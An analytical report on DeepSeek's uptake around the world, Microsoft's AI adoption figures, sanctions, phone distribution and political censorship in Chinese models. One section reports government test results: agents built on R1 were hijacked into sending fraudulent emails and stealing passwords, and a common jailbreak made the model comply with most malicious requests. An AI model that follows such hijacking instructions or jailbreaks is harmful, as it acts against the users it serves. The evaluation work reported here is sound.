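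Companies can be slow to return to a country after the law changes, as happened in Syria. The United States lifted its comprehensive sanctions on Syria in 2025 and repealed the main remaining sanctions law that December (Hallaj, 2026, *U.S. Sanctions Repeal and IP Portfolio Review*). Apple's App Store was back by September 2025, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025), and Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban* reported that many Syrians could reach Google's app store without a VPN. But in October 2025 the software company Oracle still couldn't sell directly to Syrians because of remaining sanctions, an executive told The National (*Oracle ready to enter Syria once its economy fully opens up*, 2025).

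OpenAI still hadn't added Syria to its list of supported countries by June 2026. Syrian developers complained on the company's forum, in threads such as *OpenAI availability in Syria* and *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*. In early 2025, the digital-rights group Access Now had warned that technology companies remain wary even after legal restrictions are lifted, in a statement carried by Scoop as *Access Now Demands U.S. Lift Sanctions Blocking Syria's Digital Recovery*. The US government removed another legal barrier in August 2026, when it stopped designating Syria a state sponsor of terrorism, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*.

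The United States has many sanctions on Russia and Belarus but no general embargo like the one on Cuba. Company policy therefore probably matters more in those two countries than in Cuba.

Local censorship is a separate obstacle. China's government blocks both ChatGPT and Google. *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a blog post from the software company Moveo, says the governments of Russia, Iran, Cuba and Syria block ChatGPT too. It's probably wrong about Syria, since Daily Sabah attributes the long absence of most major technology services there to sanctions. Censorship can also make a company's list misleading. Turkmenistan is on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists, but its government restricts the internet so heavily that many people there may be unable to use the services. The same restrictions should make DeepSeek harder to reach.

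In Ethiopia, where ChatGPT and Gemini were available, the remaining difficulty was paying for them. Ethiopian bank cards often fail when an American AI subscription renews, according to Plu's *Paying for Claude (Anthropic) from Ethiopia*. Plu sells a card that gets around this problem, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious. The problem also affects only paid plans, so it can't explain why someone would choose DeepSeek's free chatbot over a free American one.

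American restrictions can also affect countries that are not under sanctions. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic cut off all users in response and was due to begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The order came too late to affect Microsoft's 2025 figures, but it gives companies abroad a reason to keep an alternative.

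### Do missing rivals explain the map?

DeepSeek's six largest market shares in the table are in the six countries without ChatGPT, and range from about 23 percent in Syria to 89 percent in China. In Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where people could use at least two of DeepSeek's main American rivals, the highest estimates of its share are 18 and 17 percent.

The next four countries in the Financial Times chart are Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea. OpenAI now supports all four, but an older list, VPNCentral's *Countries Where ChatGPT is Not Available*, includes them and the top six among 32 countries without ChatGPT. Every country in DeepSeek's top ten therefore either never had official access to ChatGPT or got it late. In the countries that got it late, people had less time to get used to ChatGPT before DeepSeek appeared, which may have made them more willing to try something new.

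That idea needs caution because VPNCentral, which promotes tools for getting around blocks, isn't an authority on OpenAI's policies. Its list also includes Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which aren't in DeepSeek's top ten. Poverty and political isolation could also have both delayed ChatGPT's arrival and made DeepSeek more attractive. Still, the list covers only 32 countries, while Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies, so chance is unlikely to explain why all of DeepSeek's top ten are on it.

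Microsoft's researchers instead compared the restricted countries with Israel and South Korea, where they said established products already met local needs and few people took up DeepSeek. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of access, because Israel and South Korea are both rich and allied with the United States, and DeepSeek's share was also low in most other rich countries.

The timing in South Korea doesn't fit very well either with the idea that established products kept DeepSeek out. Microsoft dates the turning point for Korean speakers to April 2025, when OpenAI gave all users GPT-4o, which scored 75 on a Korean university entrance exam. The best free model before it had scored 16. DeepSeek's R1 came out three months earlier, when free ChatGPT was, by Microsoft's account, still poor in Korean. Uptake may also have been low because South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's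 app withdrawn from app stores for about two months in early 2025. For Israel, Microsoft's researchers offered no evidence that rivals kept DeepSeek out, beyond the low uptake itself.

Kazakhstan makes a better comparison with Russia. The two countries are neighbours with similar incomes per person, and many Kazakhs speak Russian. But ChatGPT, Claude and Google's developer services all officially support Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan isn't in the Financial Times chart, so if Microsoft had enough data, DeepSeek's market share there was at most 17 percent, at least 26 points below its 43 percent share in Russia. Missing rivals are the most obvious explanation for the gap, though politics may account for some of it, and the Russian figure may be too high if Microsoft missed people using VPNs.

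Even if missing rivals caused the whole difference, we couldn't infer how many Russians took up DeepSeek as a result, because its share also rises when people who can't get ChatGPT give up on AI. Some Russians probably did give up, since Microsoft estimated much lower overall AI use in Russia than in Kazakhstan, although missing telemetry could also explain that gap.

DeepSeek seems to benefit most where several large American services are missing at once. People who can't get ChatGPT don't automatically turn to DeepSeek. Venezuela is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries but is on Google's, and it was the only country in Cloudflare's rankings where Gemini came first.

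Missing rivals also can't explain the differences among the restricted countries. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude both Belarus and Syria, yet DeepSeek's market share was more than twice as high in Belarus. China is a special case because DeepSeek is a domestic company there, with an advantage in language and press coverage.

Syria may eventually provide a better test. If OpenAI opens ChatGPT there and DeepSeek's market share falls sharply within a few months but stays level in Iran, that would be good evidence that access matters. Microsoft would have to publish new market shares for anyone to check.

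### What did Huawei do in Africa?

The main American chatbots were mostly available in Africa, so Microsoft's researchers needed another explanation for DeepSeek's popularity there. They wrote that DeepSeek, Huawei and other Chinese companies had promoted and deployed the platform through partnerships, outreach and "integration with telecom services", but they didn't name a telephone company, a country or a date. Their source was the October 2025 Bloomberg article with the headline about DeepSeek beating OpenAI and Google.

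Africa Briefing's *DeepSeek takes cheap AI across Africa* (2025), a summary of the Bloomberg story, describes a gathering at Qhala, a technology hub in Nairobi, Kenya. Harrison Li, Huawei Cloud's chief solutions architect for sub-Saharan Africa, presented DeepSeek's model to developers and business leaders there. Huawei and High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, were offering packages that combined the model with Huawei's hosting and data services. Qhala's chief executive told Bloomberg that the price was very low.

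ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek Chatbot Expansion in Africa Raises Alarms* (2025) reported that some Kenyan technology startups were using DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to analyse economic data and assess investment risks. The US military's Africa Command, which publishes the magazine, has reason to emphasise the dangers of Chinese technology, but the claim that startups used these models doesn't depend on the technology being dangerous.

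The magazine also repeated the Bloomberg story's account of James Ong'ang'a, who runs the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning. He avoided DeepSeek because he believed the Chinese government could get access to users' data, and he preferred Western open models running on local devices. His concern applies much less to a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights than to DeepSeek's chatbot and API.

Huawei's packages are unlikely to have had much direct effect on Microsoft's figures, which leave out people who use DeepSeek's models through another company's service. The packages could have made DeepSeek better known and led some people to its chatbot. But Kenya isn't among the ten countries with the largest market shares, and a presentation in Nairobi does little to explain DeepSeek's popularity in Zimbabwe or Niger.

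The second work that Microsoft's researchers cited on DeepSeek in Africa does not discuss distribution, and mentions no deal with Huawei or a telephone company. The researchers used this commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, to support their point that open-source AI can extend Chinese influence. In the commentary, *DeepSeek R1*, Quansah (2025) argued that R1's low cost and open release could encourage African countries to work with China on AI. It came out on 25 March 2025, two months after R1, and was about what might happen rather than what had happened.

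Quansah also suggested that a US rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI to more than 120 countries, many of them African, might push them towards China. This part of the argument soon went out of date, because the US government dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

Other accounts describe a broad Chinese presence in African technology. Africa Global News lists Huawei, the equipment maker ZTE and the operator China Telecom as DeepSeek's partners, and says these companies give it access to data centres across the continent. An analyst quoted by iAfrica thought DeepSeek was being particularly careful to seize its opportunity in Africa. *China's AI push finds footprint worldwide* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that Huawei and Alibaba have been promoting open models in Africa. The Herald's *AI emerges as new frontier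 of China-Africa cooperation* describes Huawei projects in Kenyan traffic management and South African financial technology, but these projects don't show that anyone used DeepSeek.

None of this identifies an African telephone company that offered DeepSeek to its customers. Such an offer could matter a lot. If an operator let people use DeepSeek without paying for data, for example, it would be cheaper to use than ChatGPT, even though both chatbots are free. But the offer would only work if customers heard about it. When Google gave Jio's customers in India a free subscription, the operator, the country and the length of the offer were all public. Without anything comparable for DeepSeek in Africa, it is hard to accept that the telecom services Microsoft cites were a major cause.

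### Was DeepSeek the default on Chinese phones?

The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando said that in many places DeepSeek's prevalence correlated with its being a default chatbot on widely available phones from Chinese companies like Huawei. This claim isn't in Microsoft's report, and the story didn't name the places or say how strong the correlation was. The claim may have come from Lavista Ferres, whom the reporters interviewed.

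Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the phones caused people to use DeepSeek. Chinese phones sell well where people have little money, and they gained market share in Russia after Apple and Samsung stopped shipping there in 2022. DeepSeek could do well in the same places for the same reasons. US restrictions have also kept Google's apps off Huawei's new models since 2019, so if Huawei owners use DeepSeek more than other people do, the reason may be that their phones lack Gemini rather than that they include DeepSeek.

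Transsion, a company based in Shenzhen, has a larger share of Africa's smartphone market than Huawei. Its brands Tecno, Infinix and Itel together hold 52 percent, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Chinese Transsion turns to e-bikes after phone success in Africa* (2025). If phones helped DeepSeek spread across Africa, Transsion's were the most likely route.

Two of its brands, Tecno and Infinix, did announce that they would use R1. In February 2025 Tecno said it would switch its assistant, Ella, from Google's Gemini to DeepSeek, starting with the Camon 40 series. Gizguide's *TECNO unveils DeepSeek R1 support for devices* (2025) listed Honor and Huawei as the other two phone brands that had switched, but did not list Itel.

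There is no good evidence that any brand preinstalled DeepSeek's own app on phones sold in Africa. Using R1 inside an assistant is different, because the owner of a Camon 40 would talk to Ella and might never learn which company's model was answering.

It's also unclear how long Tecno relied on DeepSeek. Business Quest, a Kenyan site, describes Ella as built on Gemini, but its undated article probably predates the switch to DeepSeek, because it also promotes the Spark 30, a phone from 2024. By early 2026 Tecno was working with Google again, as the title of Android Central's *How Tecno's partnership with Google Cloud is taking its 'practical AI'* shows. Tecno may have kept DeepSeek for some tasks, since an assistant can use several models.

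Tecno processed more than 500 million AI requests in 2025, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *TECNO Unveils AI Investment Strategies and Upgraded Ella AI Assistant* (2026). About 100 million of these involved processing images, which leaves roughly 33 million other requests a month across all of Tecno's markets. DeepSeek's website had 315 million visits in July 2025, and one visit can include many questions. So even if DeepSeek had handled all of those other requests, they would have added little to its use worldwide.

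They could have mattered much more in the poorest countries. The World Bank economists' figures imply that DeepSeek's website had at most about 1.5 million visits from all low-income countries in April 2025. A few million requests through Ella would be a lot by comparison. But Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers, so those requests wouldn't appear in its estimates of DeepSeek's market share. The phones may have given more Africans access to a DeepSeek model than the map shows, but they can't directly explain the shares on it.

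A phone's built-in assistant also doesn't stop its owner from choosing another one. In January 2026, people used ChatGPT on 22.9 percent of Kenya's active smartphones, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in News Trends' *TECNO Launches Localised AI in Kenya*. If Transsion's share of phones in Kenya is close to its share of the African market, many of those phones were Tecno, Infinix or Itel models.

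## What did Microsoft's researchers conclude from DeepSeek's rise?

Microsoft's researchers thought DeepSeek had made AI easier to get for millions of people and that many future users might come from the Global South, but they did not predict that it would narrow the adoption gap. They also thought open models could extend Chinese influence. Independent tests partly support that concern, because DeepSeek's models often refuse political questions or repeat the Chinese government's position. How often they do so depends on the language of the question and who runs the model.

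### Did they expect the gap to narrow?

In their last sentence on DeepSeek, Microsoft's researchers wrote that it had "clearly lowered entry barriers for millions", which suggested to them that the next billion AI users "may emerge" from the Global South. This is the closest statement in the January report to the idea that DeepSeek's growth "could narrow the gap", which the Associated Press attributed to the report in the opening sentence of its story on ClickOrlando.

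About four fifths of the people Microsoft counts live in the Global South, so the region can supply most of the world's new AI users and still fall further behind the Global North in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's figures imply that the South accounted for roughly two thirds of the increase in users in the second half of 2025, yet the gap widened.

In its blog summary, Microsoft described narrowing the divide as "the challenge ahead" rather than something DeepSeek was already doing. Lavista Ferres was more pessimistic, telling the Associated Press that his team was "concerned that that divide will continue to widen", although the AP story opens with the possibility that it could narrow.

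Reporters also made stronger claims about what DeepSeek had already achieved. ClickOrlando reported a finding that DeepSeek had fuelled wider AI adoption across the developing world, and Criddle wrote that R1 had helped speed up adoption worldwide, especially in the Global South. These claims may have come from Microsoft, as its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) had already claimed in September of that year that DeepSeek's launch "rapidly accelerated global AI uptake".

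The January report does not estimate how many DeepSeek users were new to AI. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek raises DeepSeek's market share but does not change the AI User Share. The jump in Chinese use after R1 is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek brought in new users in China. Microsoft has published no comparable evidence for Ethiopia or Cuba.

Euronews' version of the ClickOrlando story went further, describing DeepSeek as "surpassing" American models in many developing nations. That is possible in Belarus, and perhaps in Cuba and Russia. In Africa, DeepSeek has no more than a fifth of any country's market, even by the highest figures in the press.

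Microsoft's May update instead attributed the gap to poor access to electricity, internet connections and digital skills, none of which a free chatbot can supply. IT之家 reported that the gap had widened again by September.

### Influence or choice?

The researchers concluded that DeepSeek's spread showed how open-source AI "can function as a geopolitical instrument" where Western platforms can't easily operate. They added that open systems can spread widely "with limited oversight", which raised questions about standards and safety. They didn't explain how DeepSeek would exert influence or offer evidence that it had changed anyone's opinions.

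Quansah's commentary, which the researchers cited in support, is mostly about what Africa could gain. Quansah recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI had once called it hopeless to build an AI system with $10 million. R1 seemed to show otherwise, although Quansah acknowledged that many doubted its reported cost of $5.6 million. African developers could adapt the model to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, or build financial services on it.

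Quansah did not expect this to happen by itself, because Africa would still need computing power, data centres, research laboratories and supportive governments, and would make no progress by depending on outsiders. The commentary quotes a Ghanaian adage that whoever takes the lead in a race may still lose it. Microsoft's researchers could fairly cite the commentary for the possibility that African countries would turn to China, but they left out most of its argument.

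Chinese institutions present the same spread as a public benefit. In one publication, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses DeepSeek as an example of how open, cheap technology could make AI a shared public good. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping urged Communist Party officials to bridge what he called the global intelligence divide by helping the Global South develop.

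Xi's remark appears in *Guided Intelligence*, a much more critical China Media Project study of how Chinese AI spreads official narratives. Even its writers, Colville, Yang and colleagues, call China's cheap, open models "a boon for developing nations" in many ways, but they add that China may get something in return. At a summit in September 2024, Chinese officials and African heads of state agreed on a plan that included building up AI in Africa. In exchange, they say, the African Union would adhere to China's vision of AI security.

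Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share are more relevant to the kind of influence Lavista Ferres described, which works through the answers people get from the chatbot. They are a poor measure of influence through deals between governments, which don't depend on how many Ethiopians use it.

### How does DeepSeek answer political questions?

Lavista Ferres told the Associated Press that DeepSeek's models follow "the same type of access to the internet that China has", so they answer political questions very differently from American models. He thought this could "have an influence on the world".

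The first half of his claim is well supported. Companies in China must register AI services with the government before public launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a report by the Central European research institute CEIAS. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time, and the Western ones no more than 3 percent. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship, and not just weaker technology, caused it.

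In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published test results for DeepSeek's R1, the May 2025 update to R1, and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, these models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

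The more recent *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which covers the V4 models, tests whether models will help with information operations, meaning organised attempts to shape what people believe. V4-Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. V4-Pro's compliance was 55 percentage points lower for claims critical of China. For more than half of the 19 models tested, the drop was less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with claims critical of China.

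These tests may overstate what people in Cuba or Syria see, because the language of the question makes a large difference. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the May 2025 version of R1 as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, that model and Kimi, made by DeepSeek's rival Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points. Kimi's score fell to 7 percent in English and was very low in Spanish and Arabic. If DeepSeek's models follow a similar pattern, a Cuban who asks in Spanish will see far less propaganda than a user in Shanghai who asks in Chinese.

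In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read answers to 32 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese and found propaganda in 78 percent of DeepSeek's answers and factual errors in 34 percent. The paper also shows that small tests can mislead. In a test with eight questions, a DeepSeek model from March 2025 appeared to single out China-related topics by a margin of 75 points, but the margin disappeared when the test was expanded to 32 questions.

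Asking in English doesn't always avoid the problem. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen models gave some slanted answers only in English. The refusals aren't limited to questions about China. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek Chat also refused questions about Russia, Iran, India and the United States. For DeepSeek's users in Russia and Iran, refusals to discuss their own countries may matter more than its answers about Taiwan.

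American models have related faults. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like R1, refuses political requests with little harmful intent. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reported the same pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Because developers train models on text from the internet, Chinese state media can influence a chatbot whose maker has no ties to the Chinese government.

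So Lavista Ferres was right about DeepSeek's answers, but his point about their effect on the world is harder to judge. These tests measure what a model writes when researchers ask about sensitive subjects, not how often people in Harare or Minsk ask such questions or whether they believe the answers. A student who uses DeepSeek only for equations will probably never come across the censorship.

### Does censorship come with the weights?

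DeepSeek's chatbot may give different answers from its downloadable model, because a company that runs a chatbot can add filters and instructions that aren't included in the download.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as its government and history. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable, and neither stood out from the other models.

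This could mean that much of the censorship is in DeepSeek's own service. But Amazon's version may also differ in other ways, and other researchers have found censorship in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1's censorship is more than superficial and that not everyone can remove it, but that it isn't permanent. Some groups have trained R1 further on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse. Others have found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both methods reduced refusals and left most of the model's other abilities intact.

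A model that refuses fewer questions can still give slanted answers. Colville and colleagues argue that many early testers asked DeepSeek only about famous taboos such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, then assumed that a version willing to answer was free of state influence. Tests of these "uncensored" versions still found official framing. The researchers also tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official framing. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the study. Because the study is qualitative, it is better evidence that the slant can persist than of how common it is.

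Open weights also let people add censorship. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local versions of Chinese models censored material on human rights or promoted a narrower definition of them. A government that hosts its own copy of DeepSeek can decide what the model avoids, which gives that government an influence over users that Beijing doesn't control.

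People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot, the only ones Microsoft's map can show, can't retrain the model or choose its filters.

### Is DeepSeek capable and secure?

Lavista Ferres also called DeepSeek a "good model" for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and CAISI's results support that assessment. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. V3.1 came out a few months before he spoke, and V4-Pro a few months after.

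| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 63% | 74% | 81% |

DeepSeek was behind OpenAI on every test but close enough to be useful for schoolwork and ordinary programming. V4-Pro did much worse on CAISI's own private coding test, solving 44 percent compared with GPT-5.5's 78 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Developers can't prepare a model for a test they haven't seen, so the private result may be a better guide to how it handles difficult new work.

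Security was a greater weakness. CAISI tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on the May 2025 version of R1 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same version of R1 complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

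The US government had a political stake in these results. CAISI ran the tests under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and in NIST's announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, differences as large as 94 against 8 percent are unlikely to come from a biased choice of questions alone. The results are now old, and when CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026, it reported only on the model's abilities and cost.

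These weaknesses support the researchers' worry about oversight, because anyone who downloads a model also gets its weak safeguards. DeepSeek can quickly improve its own chatbot, but it can't fix or recall copies that other people run. This limit applies to every open model, including Meta's Llama.

Whatever people type into DeepSeek's chatbot goes to DeepSeek's computers, while a firm that runs the model's weights on its own machines can keep its data private. Governments have mostly worried about the chatbot. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit DeepSeek's use over alleged security risks. Italy, Denmark and the Czech Republic barred government agencies from using it on their devices, and Belgian officials reportedly stopped using it in December 2025, according to Euronews' version of the ClickOrlando story.

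Hijacked agents pose little risk to a shopkeeper in Niamey who uses the chatbot to write advertisements, but they would pose a serious risk to a bank that connected a DeepSeek agent to its customers' accounts.

### What did Brad Smith add?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the researchers' data to argue that American companies were in a contest with China. He told Criddle that China now had at least one competitive open model and that state subsidies helped it undercut American prices. He said American companies had better chips and "a stronger reputation for trust" but still had to compete on price. He also warned that if Western companies and governments neglected Africa, AI systems at odds with democratic values could take hold there.

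The researchers shared some of this outlook but were more cautious. In their summary, they mention a "race" between the United States and China to promote their national models, but they don't refer to subsidies or democratic values, or ask for money.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted international development banks or other lenders to help pay for African data centres and electricity, because he didn't think private investment could match subsidised Chinese competitors. He repeated the argument at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said the AI divide was "getting worse, not better" (New Kerala, 2026, *Microsoft Urges Action to Close Widening AI Divide*). Microsoft announced there that it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to the Global South (Smith and Crampton, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*). Smith called that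 sum "not nearly enough" (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*).

DeepSeek's market shares gave Smith new examples for an argument he was already making. As heise online points out, he wrote about a "golden opportunity for American AI" and growing foreign competition at the beginning of 2025, a year before Microsoft published the figures.

His argument also combines the adoption gap, which is about how many people use AI at all, with the contest with China, which is about whose AI they use. If every DeepSeek user in Zimbabwe switched to Copilot, Microsoft would benefit but the adoption gap would stay the same. Cheaper and more reliable electricity could help with both problems. A new data centre might make chatbots faster or keep data in the country, but it wouldn't connect a village that has no power.

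DeepSeek's largest market shares outside China are in a few isolated countries, and India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are not among its ten strongest markets. The headline of Criddle's article, in which Microsoft warns that China is "winning" the AI race outside the West, is therefore too strong.

### Does Microsoft's interest matter?

Microsoft sells a rival chatbot, rents out computing power and would benefit if development banks helped to pay for the infrastructure its services need. None of this appears in the two pages on DeepSeek in the January report. Lavista Ferres replied that his lab takes a broader view, which may well be true, but readers can't check it.

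In January 2025 Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers of its Azure cloud service. That year it also barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app. The two decisions are compatible, since data sent to a copy of R1 on Azure does not go to DeepSeek. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek's chatbot while doing business by hosting its open-weight model.

There is little sign that this interest distorted what the researchers wrote about DeepSeek. They praised its openness, called its invitation to outside testers unusually transparent and credited it with helping millions of people. They were harder on the United States, which they described as lagging far behind smaller countries in AI use. RAND found a similar geographic pattern using another company's data.

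Microsoft's interest is easier to see in what it chose to emphasise. Its May update did not mention DeepSeek in the main text, but it named Microsoft's GitHub Copilot among the tools behind a 78 percent rise in code uploads. The researchers' two main conclusions, that the divide is growing and that China is gaining influence, are also the two best arguments for the public investment Smith wants. That does not make either conclusion wrong, but Microsoft could make the second more convincing by publishing DeepSeek's market share for every country, with the method and sample sizes.

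## Could DeepSeek narrow the gap, and has it?

DeepSeek probably narrowed the adoption gap in early 2025 by bringing many people in China to AI for the first time, but Microsoft's figures for the gap start too late to show this. The gap has widened in every period since. Outside China, there is little sign that DeepSeek has brought developing countries closer to rich ones.

### How has the gap changed?

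Microsoft released its estimates for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September. They again cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). IT之家 and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) both give the figures in the last row of this table:

| Period | AI User Share, Global North | AI User Share, Global South | Adoption gap, in points | North's share divided by South's |
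|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Because the periods differ in length, the growth of the gap is easier to compare as a monthly rate. Measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the next, the gap grew by about 0.13 points a month in late 2025, 0.33 in early 2026 and 0.17 in the spring. It is still widening, but more slowly than at the start of the year.

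The ClickOrlando story confuses half-years with three-month periods. The mistake may have started with Microsoft, whose researchers wrote in January that South Korea had climbed seven places "in just three months", although they were comparing two half-years.

### Points or percentages?

Microsoft's researchers also wrote in January that AI adoption had grown "nearly twice as fast" in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, since adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. But relative to its starting level, adoption grew 7.9 percent in the North and 7.6 percent in the South, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

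The North pulled ahead by both measures in the first quarter of 2026, when its share grew by 11.3 percent and the South's by 9.2 percent. In the second quarter the South's share grew slightly faster, by 5.2 percent compared with 4.7 percent, though rounding could explain this difference too. Throughout the period, people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

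If the North's AI adoption rate stays at 1.78 times the South's, it will be about 53 percent when the South's reaches 30 percent, and the gap will have grown to 23 percentage points. The South's rate would have had to grow by 8.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to keep the gap from widening.

Microsoft's list of the ten countries that gained most in late 2025 ranks them by percentage points, which favors countries that started with a higher share of AI users. All ten are high-income economies. Belgium came tenth with a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Ethiopia's AI User Share started at 6.4 percent, so it would have had to grow by 39 percent in half a year to match Belgium's gain.

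The gap in percentage points is still worth reporting because it shows how many more people in every hundred use AI in one place than in another. But it's normal for this gap to widen while a technology is spreading, and that doesn't by itself show that AI use is growing more slowly in poorer countries.

The gap should eventually shrink as richer countries run out of new users, but they don't seem close to that yet. In 2025 Misra and colleagues saw AI use levelling off at 25 to 40 percent in richer countries, and thought this might be a ceiling under current conditions. But by the second quarter of 2026, according to InfoQuest, AI use had reached 49.9 percent in Ireland, 49.6 percent in France and 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates.

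### What happened in China after R1?

The best evidence that DeepSeek can bring people to AI comes from China. Misra and colleagues charted the AI User Share in China and the United States using a three-month average. After DeepSeek released R1, China's share rose from 8 to 20 percent, or more than 195 million people, while the American share stayed at about 25 percent. A worldwide rise in interest in AI would probably have raised both shares.

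Microsoft's country tables give lower figures for China: 15.4 percent in the first half of 2025, 16.3 percent in the second half and 16.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The 15.4 percent probably includes months before R1. For example, if Chinese use was 8 percent for four months and 20 percent for the next six, the average would be 15.2 percent.

The figure for the second half of 2025 is harder to explain, since all of those months came after R1's release. Chinese use may have fallen from its peak as excitement faded, just as visits to DeepSeek's website fell worldwide. Or Microsoft may have kept the older months in its average. In the same example, an average from October 2024 to the end of 2025 would be 16.8 percent, close to the published figure. That average would have risen to 17.3 percent by March 2026, but Microsoft reported only 16.4 percent. Both explanations therefore imply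 that Chinese use fell at some point after its peak, although Microsoft's limited data from China could also explain the figures.

Even by the lower figures, China's AI User Share doubled. That was enough to raise the average for the whole Global South, because China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population. Microsoft must count China in the South, since the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people, too few to include China as well as the United States, Europe and Japan.

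If China's share had stayed at 8 percent, the South's would have been about 12.2 percent in the second half of 2025 instead of 14.1, and the gap would have been 12.5 points instead of 10.6. But China's share would surely have grown somewhat without DeepSeek. Microsoft estimated that AI use worldwide grew by 35 percent between October 2024 and the end of 2025, and growth at that rate would have taken China's share to about 11 percent. On this more cautious assumption, DeepSeek made the gap about 1.3 points smaller than it would otherwise have been.

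The release of R1 is the one time DeepSeek is likely to have narrowed the gap, but Microsoft's figures can't show whether it did. The first figure covers the first half of 2025, which includes the months after the release, and there is no published figure from before it.

China has since held back the South's average. China's AI User Share rose by only 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, according to the country table Microsoft published in May. In the rest of the South, the share rose from about 13.4 to 15.1 percent, a relative increase of about 12 percent, roughly the same as in the North. If China's share had grown as fast as the rest of the South's, the gap would have widened by about 1.1 points that quarter instead of 1.5.

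The gap between China and the United States also narrowed and then widened. It shrank from about 17 points to 5 after R1's release, based on Misra and colleagues' three-month averages. In the country tables, it was 10.9 points in the first half of 2025 and 14.9 points in early 2026.

Some of China's apparent stall may come from Microsoft's list of AI services, which leaves out ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. If people in China switched from DeepSeek to Doubao and used none of the listed services, they would no longer be counted in the AI User Share, despite still using AI.

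### How many DeepSeek users were new to AI?

DeepSeek narrows the adoption gap only if it attracts people who would not otherwise use AI, and attracts more of them per hundred people in the Global South than in the Global North.

The table gives a rough estimate based on China's figures. The estimate relies on the assumptions that DeepSeek's market share of 89 percent is the percentage of AI users who use it, and that hardly anyone in China used it before R1.

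| Percentage of working-age people in China | Before R1 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used DeepSeek | about 0% | 14.5% |
| Used only other AI services | about 8% | 1.8% |
| AI User Share | 8% | 16.3% |

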